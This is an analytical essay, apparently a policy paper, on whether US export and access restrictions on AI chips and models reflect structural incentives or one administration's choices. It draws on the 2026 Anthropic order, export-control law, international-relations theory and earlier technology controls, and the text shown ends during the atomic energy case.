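# Do US restrictions on AI exports and access outlast administrations? The evidence for structural causes and for one government's choices

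## The restrictions and the two explanations offered for them

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

The order added to American rules on who may obtain advanced AI and the means of making it. Earlier rules had dealt mainly with AI chips and the machines that make them. Most of the rules are export controls, which bar goods, software or technology from going to certain places or people without a government licence. Some are better described as access restrictions, which limit who may use a technology that stays where it is, such as a model running on its maker's servers. The Commerce Department's Bureau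 of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian technology with military uses and handles most of the rules on AI.

These restrictions have two competing explanations. One is that any American government in this situation would do much the same because it would face the same structural incentives, meaning reasons to restrict that come from the country's position, laws and institutions rather than from who governs. The other is that the restrictions result from the aims, quarrels and bargains of the people in office, so a different president would have produced different ones.

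A week after the order, Afek Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, presented a version of the structural account to European readers in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. He wrote that export controls on national security grounds are "not unique to the current US government". He cites as precedent the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips and put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe. On this account, Europe could have anticipated that Washington would at some point restrict models as well, and could have built more computing capacity of its own or bargained for guaranteed early access to the most capable systems. Instead, the European Union obtained access to Mythos about two months after a small group of American organisations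 had.

Shamir saw differences between the two measures. He noted that the 2026 order came faster and that its motives were harder to read, given Anthropic's recent clash with the Pentagon. He thought it plausible that officials wanted Fable off the market for everyone, including Americans, and used export law to do it. His claim is thus about a general practice, and it allows that one government's attitude may have shaped this particular case. It also rests on a precedent that the next administration moved to rescind within four months, which defenders of the opposing account can equally cite.

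Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) focuses on the administration itself. The London institute described its policy as volatile and ad hoc, and treated the order as part of a continuing dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the order, President Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of new models, then issued a slimmer one that expressly barred mandatory licensing. Soon afterwards, it adds, his administration imposed what critics regarded as licensing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has supported Anthropic in court, objected that other models with similar offensive cyber abilities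 faced no export controls, and raised the possibility that the government meant to punish the company for refusing its demands.

Singling out one firm is real evidence for the one-administration account, since a national interest in guarding a dangerous capability would apply to every firm that had it. It is much weaker evidence that another government would have left all such models alone. Some observers saw a reason for the order that had little to do with Anthropic. *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, saw the order as a logical step because chip controls had underdelivered, with China finding other ways to get computing power and train capable models. Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allowed that the order might be a legitimate response to a cybersecurity concern or a misguided one, and rejected only the idea of a deliberate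 "kill switch" against Europe.

### What the government can control

The restrictions fall on five different things, and export law fits some of them much better than others.

Chips are the simplest case because they are physical goods that inspectors can count and stop. Developers train and run large models on specialised processors, especially those made by the American company Nvidia, so denying a rival these chips limits its current computing power. Controls on chipmaking equipment also limit its ability to make its own. Japan and the Netherlands supply such equipment too, so the United States negotiated with both governments to align their controls, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounted.

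Rented computing power is harder to restrict, because a company in Beijing can use chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. BIS issued a rule against this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the rule controls the chip and what its owner does with it, BIS did not have to redefine renting as exporting.

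The government can control a finished model's weights or the use of a hosted model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests over the internet. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explained that, legally, export controls fit weights best because weights are the technology itself. He noted that a control on weights alone would affect the developer's own foreign engineers, but not ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive the weights.

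It is doubtful whether remote use of a running model is an export. Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, so long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export jurisdiction to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein observed that this suggests members thought existing law did not cover it. He also described an intermediate theory, in which particular outputs of a model, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might count as exports even if access to the model does not, because the regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items.

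Bureau of Industry and Security regulations exempt most published technology and software. Technology or software counts as published when its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on the open internet. On its face, the exemption covers the weights of models that anyone can download, so controls on models mainly affect developers who keep their weights private.

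### How a control works

BIS draws most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), codified in the U.S. Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019). The act covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. It directs the president to control exports for purposes that include preserving US military superiority and keeping other countries from getting anything that would add significantly to their military potential and so harm American security. But it also requires officials to consider the effect on the American economy, avoid damaging the country's technological leadership, and have a process for assessing foreign availability, the extent to which a buyer refused by one country can get an equivalent elsewhere.

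The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules under the act, set out what an exporter has to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guide *Steps for Using the EAR* reduces the task to a few questions of fact about the item, its destination, its recipient and its use. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. Items that are covered by the regulations but not listed go into a residual class. For most entries, a Country Chart shows whether the exporter needs a licence for a given destination and reason for control; a few entries name the destinations themselves. A prohibited end user or end use can create a licence requirement even for an item in the residual class. If a licence is required and no exception removes the requirement, the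 exporter applies to BIS for one.

Officials then judge the application under a stated review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless there is a reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal, and some lawyers regard this as close to a ban. Case-by-case review lies between the two. The review policy can change while the earlier steps stay the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS reviewed sales to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, under a presumption of denial until January 2026, when it moved to case-by-case review for chips that pass certain tests. Sellers still needed a licence after the change.

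The Entity List, one of several other instruments that extend this basic scheme, is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign companies and bodies to which exports need a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on it. BIS gives each entry its own licence requirement and review policy. One entry is AR Sales, an Indian company that the committee found had diverted, or tried to divert, American goods to Russia (Federal Register, 2025). Exporters now need a licence to send it any item subject to the regulations, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

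The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, including those sold by one foreign firm to another. It covers an item if it is bound for a specified country or end user and is either the direct product of specified American technology or software, or made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In 2020 BIS used the rule to control chips that foreign plants made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

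An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling one company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence for a named export. ECRA allows BIS to notify companies individually or by amending its regulations, so a letter can take effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, and that they often preceded public rules. The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review quoted its licence requirement on the two named models and observed that the department could in principle have classified them on the control list instead.

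That letter also relied on the idea of a deemed export, which is how an export order could apply to engineers working in San Francisco. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons do not count as foreign for this purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing source code counts as a deemed export, but releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not.

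Every administration since Barack Obama's has used some of these tools. The summary below draws on the Federal Register (2016) for the Obama reforms and on the Congressional Research Service for most of what came later.

| Administration | Main actions |
|---|---|
| Obama (2009–2017) | Revised export rules, partly to reduce burdens on exporters; allowed American firms to sell a range of chip products and services in China |
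| First Trump (2017–2021) | Put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List; extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
| Biden (2021–2025) | Controlled advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole; issued the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Second Trump (2025– ) | Rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule; eased licensing of some AI chips for China; restricted two Anthropic models, then released them; controlled chips used for remote access |

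### Three claims about what persists

The restrictions could outlast an administration in three senses. First, later governments may still be willing to deny some foreigners AI technology that American firms would gladly sell them. Second, the targets may stay the same, in practice China and the companies tied to it. Third, the strictness and the instruments may persist, so that a given buyer faces much the same terms under the same kind of rule.

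In actual cases, some of these claims hold while others don't. BIS eased the terms of its H200 review, but China was still the target and the seller still needed a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, so the list of destinations grew while China remained the concern. The June 2026 order changed the target itself. It covered every foreigner, including citizens of the close allies that the AI Diffusion Rule had exempted, and it was issued as a private letter, whereas the Biden administration had published a rule.

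Shamir and Chatham House disagree less than they seem to, because their claims are mostly about different things. Shamir's argument requires only that American governments remain inclined to restrict frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Chatham House objected mostly to the instruments used and to their unpredictable use. The inclination could be permanent even if one president acted on it erratically and another followed settled procedure.

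The claim about disposition also has a weakness, because it is very easy to satisfy. ECRA requires the president to control exports, so the survival of some control on some item under a new president shows almost nothing. To be informative, the claim has to be about a restriction that has drawbacks for the government, such as continuing to refuse China the best AI chips even though Nvidia loses sales and Beijing offers concessions in return. For a foreign company or ministry making plans, strictness may matter more than disposition. A buyer who gets chips after a slow review is much better off than one who gets none, even if both face a government with the same attitude.

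### Control, promotion and leverage

The purpose of a restriction can also change while the restriction stays in place. Sam Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper based on dozens of interviews, distinguishes three strategies for AI exports. The first, control, would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of close allies. It appeals mainly to national security officials and to analysts who expect AI to become dramatically more powerful soon. The second, diffusion, would spread American technology abroad quickly, before competitors entrench themselves. Its supporters are mainly businesses and analysts who expect slower progress. The third, leverage, would use access to AI to extract concessions. It attracts both people who want to promote international safety and security standards and more traditional foreign-policy figures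 who want influence over states such as the United Arab Emirates.

Winter-Levy called these groupings crude, and noted that a person may favour controls on chips but oppose controls on software. He also thought that two of the camps had always existed, the national security hawks who want to restrict the flow of technology and the American corporations that want to keep their foreign customers. If so, a new president inherits the contest between them and mostly influences which side is winning.

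Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) used the same division, with "promotion" in place of diffusion, and matched a policy to each aim. A government that prioritised control would require licences for exports to the whole world and deny them by default. One that prioritised promotion would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. One that wanted leverage would negotiate separate deals, offering chips in exchange for concessions such as lower tariffs or divestment from China. The article favoured country tiers as a compromise among the three aims.

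It made the legal point that a worldwide licence requirement would serve an American monopoly and a bargaining strategy equally well, and that the two would differ in whether officials meant to grant the licences. The text of a rule is therefore a poor guide to its aim. Granting a licence doesn't show that a government has given up on control either, since it can bargain only with what it can withhold. An administration can also pursue several aims at once. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to export complete American AI systems to allies and partners; Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) described how the order against Anthropic conflicted with it eleven months later.

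### What each explanation predicts

If structural incentives drive the restrictions, the restrictions should change in response to changes in the rival, the technology and the supply of alternatives. If one government's choices drive them, they should change in response to elections, appointments, lobbying and deals. The table applies both explanations to three situations.

| Situation | If structural incentives decide | If one government's choices decide |
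|---|---|---|
| A new party takes office; the rival and the technology stay the same | The new government may rename or rewrite the controls, but the same buyers still go without the same items | Controls move towards the new president's aims within months; officials repeal inherited rules and do not replace them |
| The rival or the technology changes; the same people govern | Controls spread to each new item as its military value becomes clear, and loosen where buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere | Controls change only if the people in office take an interest, and may miss an important technology or fix on a minor one |
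| Neither changes | Controls stay roughly where they are | Controls still tighten and loosen, in step with trade talks, pressure from companies or personal disputes |

The last row is the most useful because it rules out the main competing causes. A reversal within a few weeks, under the same president and with the same rival and models, is hard to attribute to structural causes. Controls that stay the same over such a period are weaker evidence, since the government may have had no reason to revisit its choice. The first row is hard to use in practice, although it seems the most natural test. There were only three handovers from the Obama administration to the second Trump term, and Trump was either the incoming or the outgoing president in each. AI also advanced so much over those years that the technology changed along with the party in power.

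A mixed result could mean that each explanation accounts for different parts of the policy. Structural causes might determine the US inclination to restrict and the country it targets, while the government of the day decides how strict the controls are and which instruments to use. If so, China would face controls on the best chips under any president, but nobody could say a year ahead which chips those would be or what a licence would cost.

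One government's choice may also become a structural cause over time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* condemned the June order as selective treatment of a disfavoured firm. It also argued that the order's effects would outlast the dispute, because using export law in this way once had created a standing tool for "this administration or any future one". If a later president uses that tool, that will be poor evidence that the original order was bound to happen. Evidence for that would have to come from before June 2026, or from other governments that faced similar pressures without the American precedent to follow.

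## Theories of why a leading state controls technology

Scholars developed most of the structural explanation before AI chips were worth controlling, mainly by studying trade between military rivals. They disagreed about whether the incentive to restrict comes from the rivalry itself, a country's position in global networks, or the habits of the people who run its foreign policy. An event that refutes one of these explanations may not refute the others.

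### Trade with a rival

When two countries trade, both usually become richer. A government that fears the other country will also ask which gained more, because wealth pays for weapons. Political scientists call gaining more than the other country a relative gain.

Joanne Gowa explains how trade affects national security in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989). Trade lets a country produce more with the same resources, so it can move some of them to its armed forces. Trade with an ally therefore strengthens one's own side, while trade with an adversary adds to the threat. The company making the sale does not bear the harm from that added threat, so its government has a reason to intervene even when the sale is profitable.

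Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. While the United States had no peer, selling its technology widely seemed to carry little strategic risk. Now a rival could absorb or copy a frontier model released worldwide. But sales of less capable systems still spread American standards and help fund the next generation, so the article recommends close control of only the most advanced models.

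Governments have tolerated considerable trade with their adversaries. *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (Førland, 1991) points out that ending trade with Eastern Europe was the logical response to Western governments' belief that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion. Western European governments held back, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences. Cutting off trade is also less effective when buyers can find substitutes. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021), an annotated bibliography, summarises a later study that Gowa co-wrote on the First World War, which found that the war mostly rerouted trade instead of destroying it, partly because buyers could easily replace one good with another.

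Michael Mastanduno (1998), in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, tried to explain why security governs American trade policy more in some periods than in others, beginning with the number of great powers. In his account, when there are several great powers, they tend to trade heavily with each other and rely on allies who might defect, so each uses trade as an instrument of security. Two superpowers are more self-sufficient and have steadier alliances, so they can keep trade and security apart. A single dominant power has reason to link the two again to protect its position.

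Mastanduno thought that what governments do depends on the urgency of the threat and the country's standing in economic competition, as well as on structure. The American share of world output fell from 45 percent in the late 1940s to 25 percent by the late 1960s. As Americans noticed this decline in the 1970s and 1980s, officials faced more domestic pressure to pursue economic interests for their own sake.

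The relative-gains argument would fail if the United States regarded China as its main military rival and still freely sold it militarily valuable technology that nobody else could supply. Sales of goods that China could easily buy elsewhere would not count against it, since refusing to sell them would cost the seller money without keeping them from China.

### Control of networks

Rivalry may explain why a government wants to restrict technology, but not when it is able to. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain this ability by the structure of the world economy, which they describe as a set of networks through which money, goods and information flow. Newcomers tend to connect to points that already have many connections, so a few hubs come to handle much of the traffic. One such hub is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment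 instructions. The banks that built it did so for efficiency, with no strategic purpose. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can compel its operators to cooperate.

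Farrell and Newman showed that domestic institutions matter by comparing two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could monitor payments and exclude other countries, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information without any ally's consent, but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut other countries off. American market size and military power were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

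AI fits this theory unevenly, much as it fits export law. Advanced chips come from few suppliers. The developer of a hosted model can monitor requests and turn customers away, though the government may lack the legal power to order the developer to do so. Weights that anyone can download have no hub once copies have spread. Farrell and Newman likewise thought their argument was unlikely to apply to commodities with many suppliers.

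The theory also explains a state's power better than its decision to use it. Farrell and Newman's article opens with President Trump's announcement in May 2018 that he was leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposing sanctions, many of them on foreign firms. The United States' central position in finance made those sanctions effective, but that position had not changed suddenly that spring, so it cannot explain the timing. In a later chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman listed the Trump administration's eagerness to coerce among the reasons such practices had accelerated. Their theory would be refuted if a state with both the hub and the necessary laws repeatedly failed to coerce others, but not if a president simply left a chokepoint unused.

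Chokepoints may also weaken over time. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Mastanduno examined CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc. They concluded that the controlling state is tempted to restrict more than the chokepoint requires, that its partners grow reluctant to enforce the rules, and that the target meanwhile adapts. Farrell and Newman claimed only that networks resist change in the short to medium term, so the two accounts are compatible, but a chokepoint that lasts a few years is a poor basis for a permanent policy.

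### The habits of a policy establishment

Patrick Porter, a professor of international security at the University of Birmingham, argued in *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* (2018) that the United States keeps pursuing unrivalled dominance, or "primacy", through a combination of power and habit. The country's power makes dominance seem affordable, and a like-minded class of experts in Washington habitually treats the alternatives as irresponsible. These experts move between government, think tanks, universities and corporate boards.

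According to *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, Porter's Belfer Center summary of the article, this leaves a new president to choose between experienced appointees, who will defend the existing strategy, and outsiders, who may be inept. Bill Clinton promised change and took office just after the Soviet Union collapsed, yet his administration kept far more military power than defence required and enlarged NATO. Porter thought real change needed both a shock severe enough to discredit the strategy and a president willing to accept the political damage of replacing it.

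Porter treated Trump's first term as an ongoing test of his theory. *Crisis and Conviction*, his 2018 article in War on the Rocks, reported that Trump wanted to withdraw troops from Afghanistan, South Korea and Syria, but that his advisers had so far talked him out of it. Porter expected a re-elected Trump to be less constrained, and more likely to overturn the strategy if there was also a military or financial crisis.

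Export controls fit Porter's theory awkwardly because his definition of primacy includes both military preponderance and economic openness on American terms. Withholding AI chips from China serves preponderance but reduces openness, so an official with conventional habits could take either side in a licensing dispute. Porter also conceded that Trump's trade wars departed from earlier policy, which suggests that habit constrains trade less than it constrains troop deployments.

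Export control itself shows some evidence of habit. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* describes how officials experimented in the 1940s with voluntary limits on technical data, while some senators wanted to extend the Espionage Act to radar. After 1949, a bureaucracy formed around the regulations and the debate narrowed. Such routine could keep a control in place for years without anyone having to defend it. Porter's claim would be wrong if a president lastingly overturned an established policy against the establishment's advice and without a shock.

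### States and disruptive technologies

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, made the most direct case that AI restrictions were coming regardless of who governed in *Locked Down* (2026). He argued that states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing the technologies that threatened it, including tanks, missiles and supercomputers. In his account, officials may dislike this job but take it on because every visible danger creates pressure for someone to act. He expects restrictions to begin as overreach, shrink when critics object, and remain in part.

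His exception is encryption, which he thinks escaped government control in the "Crypto Wars" because the technology was too elusive for any government to contain. AI depends on large data centres, scarce chips and nervous investors, all within the government's reach. He adds that a government that controlled the best AI could use it to watch for competing efforts and stay ahead of them.

Without a reason for the exception, the theory would mean only that states control whatever they manage to control. Leicht's reason can at least be checked in advance. It also applies differently to training and to finished models, because training a frontier model takes a vast data centre but anyone can copy finished weights, as they can an encryption program. Leicht accepts that users can train the safeguards out of a downloadable model. He expects officials to discourage such models by pressuring hosting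 companies and tightening procurement rules, which might slow their spread but would not remove the copies people already have.

Foreign companies can also lack access to AI models without any government order. Leicht noted in *Cut Off* (2026) that serving a frontier model uses so much computing power that developers have to choose among customers. Developers also have a commercial reason to refuse customers who might train a cheaper imitation on a model's outputs, a practice they call distillation. Leicht expected in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that these pressures would favour trusted and American buyers. A foreign company's lack of access is therefore weak evidence that the state restricted it. Cases in which officials stopped a developer that wanted to sell are better evidence.

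Leicht's argument would be weaker if a dangerous model, run from a few data centres, remained available to everyone for years after officials understood the danger. It would also be weaker if officials completely withdrew a series of restrictions and kept no new power, procedure or informal veto.

### Beliefs, agencies and exporters

Structural theories do not easily explain why the United States chose to restrict computing power in particular, or why it did so on a large scale in October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the decision to ideas and the people who held them. AI safety researchers had proposed "compute governance", which means limiting hardware to control AI development. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark drew attention to computing power in an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The early concern was misuse by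 anyone, but it narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

In this account, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to the idea of chokepoint technologies. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, then used their posts in the White House and Commerce Department to press for controls. Officials with different beliefs might have responded to the same rivalry with subsidies or counter-espionage instead.

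The essay argues that the controls were a mistake, which is easier to argue if they were also avoidable. A structural theorist would reply that many ideas circulate in Washington, and that a government worried about China picked one that promised to slow China down. The essay also records that a new administration was adding its own chip controls by mid-2025. This weakens the claim that the controls depended entirely on Sullivan and his colleagues, although their successors may have inherited the belief along with the policy.

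The belief theory would fail if leaders who had clearly held the opposite view before taking office were free to drop a restriction but kept it. Their views would have to be on record beforehand, because a belief inferred from the policy can always be made to match it. Porter's report about Trump and the troops is this kind of evidence, because the president's wishes were known and did not prevail. But it concerns military deployments, and Trump may have cared less about chips or had more freedom to set policy on them.

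Policy can result from bargaining among officials with different jobs, and sometimes none of them wants the outcome. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, made this idea familiar. In export control, the Commerce Department hears from exporters, the Defense Department worries about a rival's weapons, and intelligence agencies want to see new capabilities first. According to Mastanduno, by the end of the 1980s the economic and security agencies were in open conflict over whose aims should come first.

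Leicht's account of 2026 describes a good deal of this bargaining, even though he concludes that the causes are structural. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in AI security because small banks feared cyberattacks. The investor David Sacks fought an early version of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and won a short delay and a shorter government review of new models. Leicht also warned that agencies gain influence by classifying information, since they can then argue that only they can judge it.

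Bargaining and routine can move a policy far from its original purpose. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by J. Fred Bucy recommended controlling the knowledge of how to design and make things. Kline and Hwang note that the panel wanted shorter CoCom lists. The Defense Department then compiled a list of critical technologies covering fifteen broad areas. Lind and Mastanduno found that the new emphasis on know-how expanded American controls, because the same knowledge served civilian and military products. Under a bargaining theory, licensing decisions should change when authority passes from one agency to another, even if the rival and the technology stay the same. The theory would be wrong if a series of such transfers made no difference to those decisions.

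The remaining possibility is that companies drive the policy. An industry captures a policy when officials use public power mainly for its benefit. In a Cato Institute paper, *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?*, Latham (1996) argued that American trade disputes with Japan often began when firms that had neglected the Japanese market sought the government's help. Capture by exporters would usually loosen export controls, because the lost sales fall on a few companies with strong reason to lobby, while the security risk is spread across the public.

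AI companies do not all want the same thing, though. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the White House to maintain strict controls on chip exports to China, according to the Cairo Review. This fits the company's stated concern with safety, and it also suits its commercial interests, because Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has no chips to sell. In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposed that allies deliberately create a friendly lobby by offering American cloud companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. A US government that later cut off the host country would then face opposition from those companies.

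The October 2022 controls are hard to explain with the simplest form of the theory, in which exporters get their way. The Cairo Review put the cost of the resulting disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars for chip and equipment makers in several countries. A defender of the theory could say that other firms gained. Refuting the broader theory would require a control that survived even though the affected American industries opposed it and none profited from it.

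Successful lobbying is also hard to tell apart from prudent policy, because lost sales hurt the country as well as the company. The two lead to different decisions when a technology becomes more dangerous while the sales at stake stay the same. A government weighing the country's gains and losses would tighten the control, while one captured by industry would leave it unchanged.

### When control pays

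An illustrative calculation shows how a government with constant aims could still change its policy. Measure everything in one arbitrary unit. Control pays when:

monthly security value of denial × months of delay > lost sales + cost of speeding up foreign substitutes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that denying a rival some capability is worth 10 a month, and that lost sales and faster foreign substitutes together cost 40. A control is then justified only if it delays the rival by more than four months. A three-month delay, for example, would bring a benefit of only 30. This arithmetic omits quarrels with allies, which Lind and Mastanduno regard as one of the main drawbacks of controls.

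The formula assumes that control gains a state time, which fits Kline and Hwang's conclusion that export controls delay the transfer of technology but cannot prevent it permanently. It also counts the reaction that control provokes as a disadvantage to that state. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure, and Germany responded to British control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless. After the United States cut off Huawei, the company built its own operating system.

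Even the expectation of a control can have this effect, because companies decide where to invest partly by guessing what governments will forbid. The economist Alasdair Smith suggested that the United States might have ended up in the worst possible position by gaining a reputation for ineffective embargoes. In the formula, such a country incurs much of the cost of a control but gains little delay.

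For AI models, the gap between the best American models and the best downloadable ones gives an estimate of the delay. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). With the invented values above, a three-month lead would not justify restricting general access to a hosted model, but a six- or seven-month lead would justify restricting its cyber capabilities. Denying cyber capabilities may well be worth more than 10 a month, which would strengthen the case for restricting them.

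A lead is only a rough upper limit on the delay that a control can cause. If the government bars a foreign company from a hosted American model, the company can wait until a downloadable one catches up, so it loses at most about three months of general capability. It loses less if it can get in through a reseller or a false account. The delay could exceed the measured lead if the restriction also slowed the follower, which is possible because some followers learn from the outputs of American models.

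With chips and manufacturing equipment, the problem is that the rival might have trailed even without controls. If China would be four months behind without them and is seven months behind with them, the controls have added three months, and in the example they fail. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union in electronics. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that anyone can isolate how much the controls contributed, and think Soviet economic inefficiency may have mattered most.

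The same uncertainty applies to China. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* argues that a country's capacity to innovate depends more on its own organisation than on foreign trade restrictions, and that Chinese organisation has some of the old Soviet faults. Lind and Mastanduno, however, see Chinese firms successfully absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. If the Hoover paper is right, much of the American lead would exist without controls, whereas Lind and Mastanduno's view implies that China will probably close the gap despite them. In either case, a government could not attribute the whole lead to its controls.

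### Whether the structural thesis can fail

On this reasoning, a government whose lead fell from seven months to three should drop a control that it had been right to impose. It should also restrict one capability while selling another. Policy can therefore change often even if the structural incentive stays constant. One objection is that a theory that allows both tightening and loosening can explain anything that happens.

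The objection applies to some of these texts. Mastanduno held that a world of two superpowers encourages a government to separate trade from security. Yet by his own account, American officials closely combined them in the early Cold War, when there were two superpowers, which he attributed to the severity of the threat. He may well be right, but adding a second cause whenever the first one fails can protect almost any theory from contrary evidence. In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicted that some American administration would use its authority over frontier models to gain leverage in other matters. He could not say when, only that he was "sure it would in due time," so no evidence could prove the prediction wrong.

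The calculation has a similar weakness because nobody can observe the monthly value of denial. With a cost of 40 and a delay of three months, control is worthwhile at a monthly value of 14 but not at 13. Anyone who chooses the value after the decision can therefore make any decision look rational.

Comparing cases in which the value should be nearly equal, whatever it is, can avoid this problem. Restricting only one of several similar models therefore counts against the structural account. Lifting a control within weeks also counts against it, unless an equivalent has appeared elsewhere, costs have risen sharply, or officials have learned something new about the model.

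That last exception could easily become another way to protect the theory from contrary evidence. In *Locked Down*, Leicht reports that officials accepted the release of Fable 5 after Anthropic had explained the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A fall in the value of denying the model to foreigners explains that decision only if officials learned about the filters during the negotiations, rather than before they imposed the restriction. Testing this requires dated evidence of what officials knew.

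Controls that outlive their usefulness also test these theories. Once a rival can get an equivalent product elsewhere, the control no longer delays the rival, but exporters still lose sales. A government that weighed the delay against the lost sales would then repeal the control. If it stays in force for years, this kind of calculation does not describe how governments behave. That would support Porter's theory, because an establishment acting from habit would probably keep the control.

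## Evidence from earlier technologies: atomic energy, computers, encryption and satellites

The United States restricted exports of new technology long before it restricted AI. The five best-known cases run from 1946 to 2013, under presidents from Harry Truman to Barack Obama, so they include many more changes of government than the AI controls do. The relevant facts in each case are who governed, who the rival was, whether buyers could get an equivalent abroad, and what changed the policy. The relaxations are the most informative part of the record, because if the country had a constant tendency to restrict, its governments would have loosened controls only when the danger had passed or the controls had stopped working.

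### Atomic energy

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 set the terms, and in 1944 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt secretly agreed to keep collaborating after the war. According to Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the 1944 agreement, and it was never carried out.

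Congress ended the partnership in 1946. A bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which put atomic energy under civilian control, at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. While Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". As passed, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Like the order of June 2026, this ban made no exception for allies. The act also allowed the death penalty for disclosing secret data in order to harm the United States.

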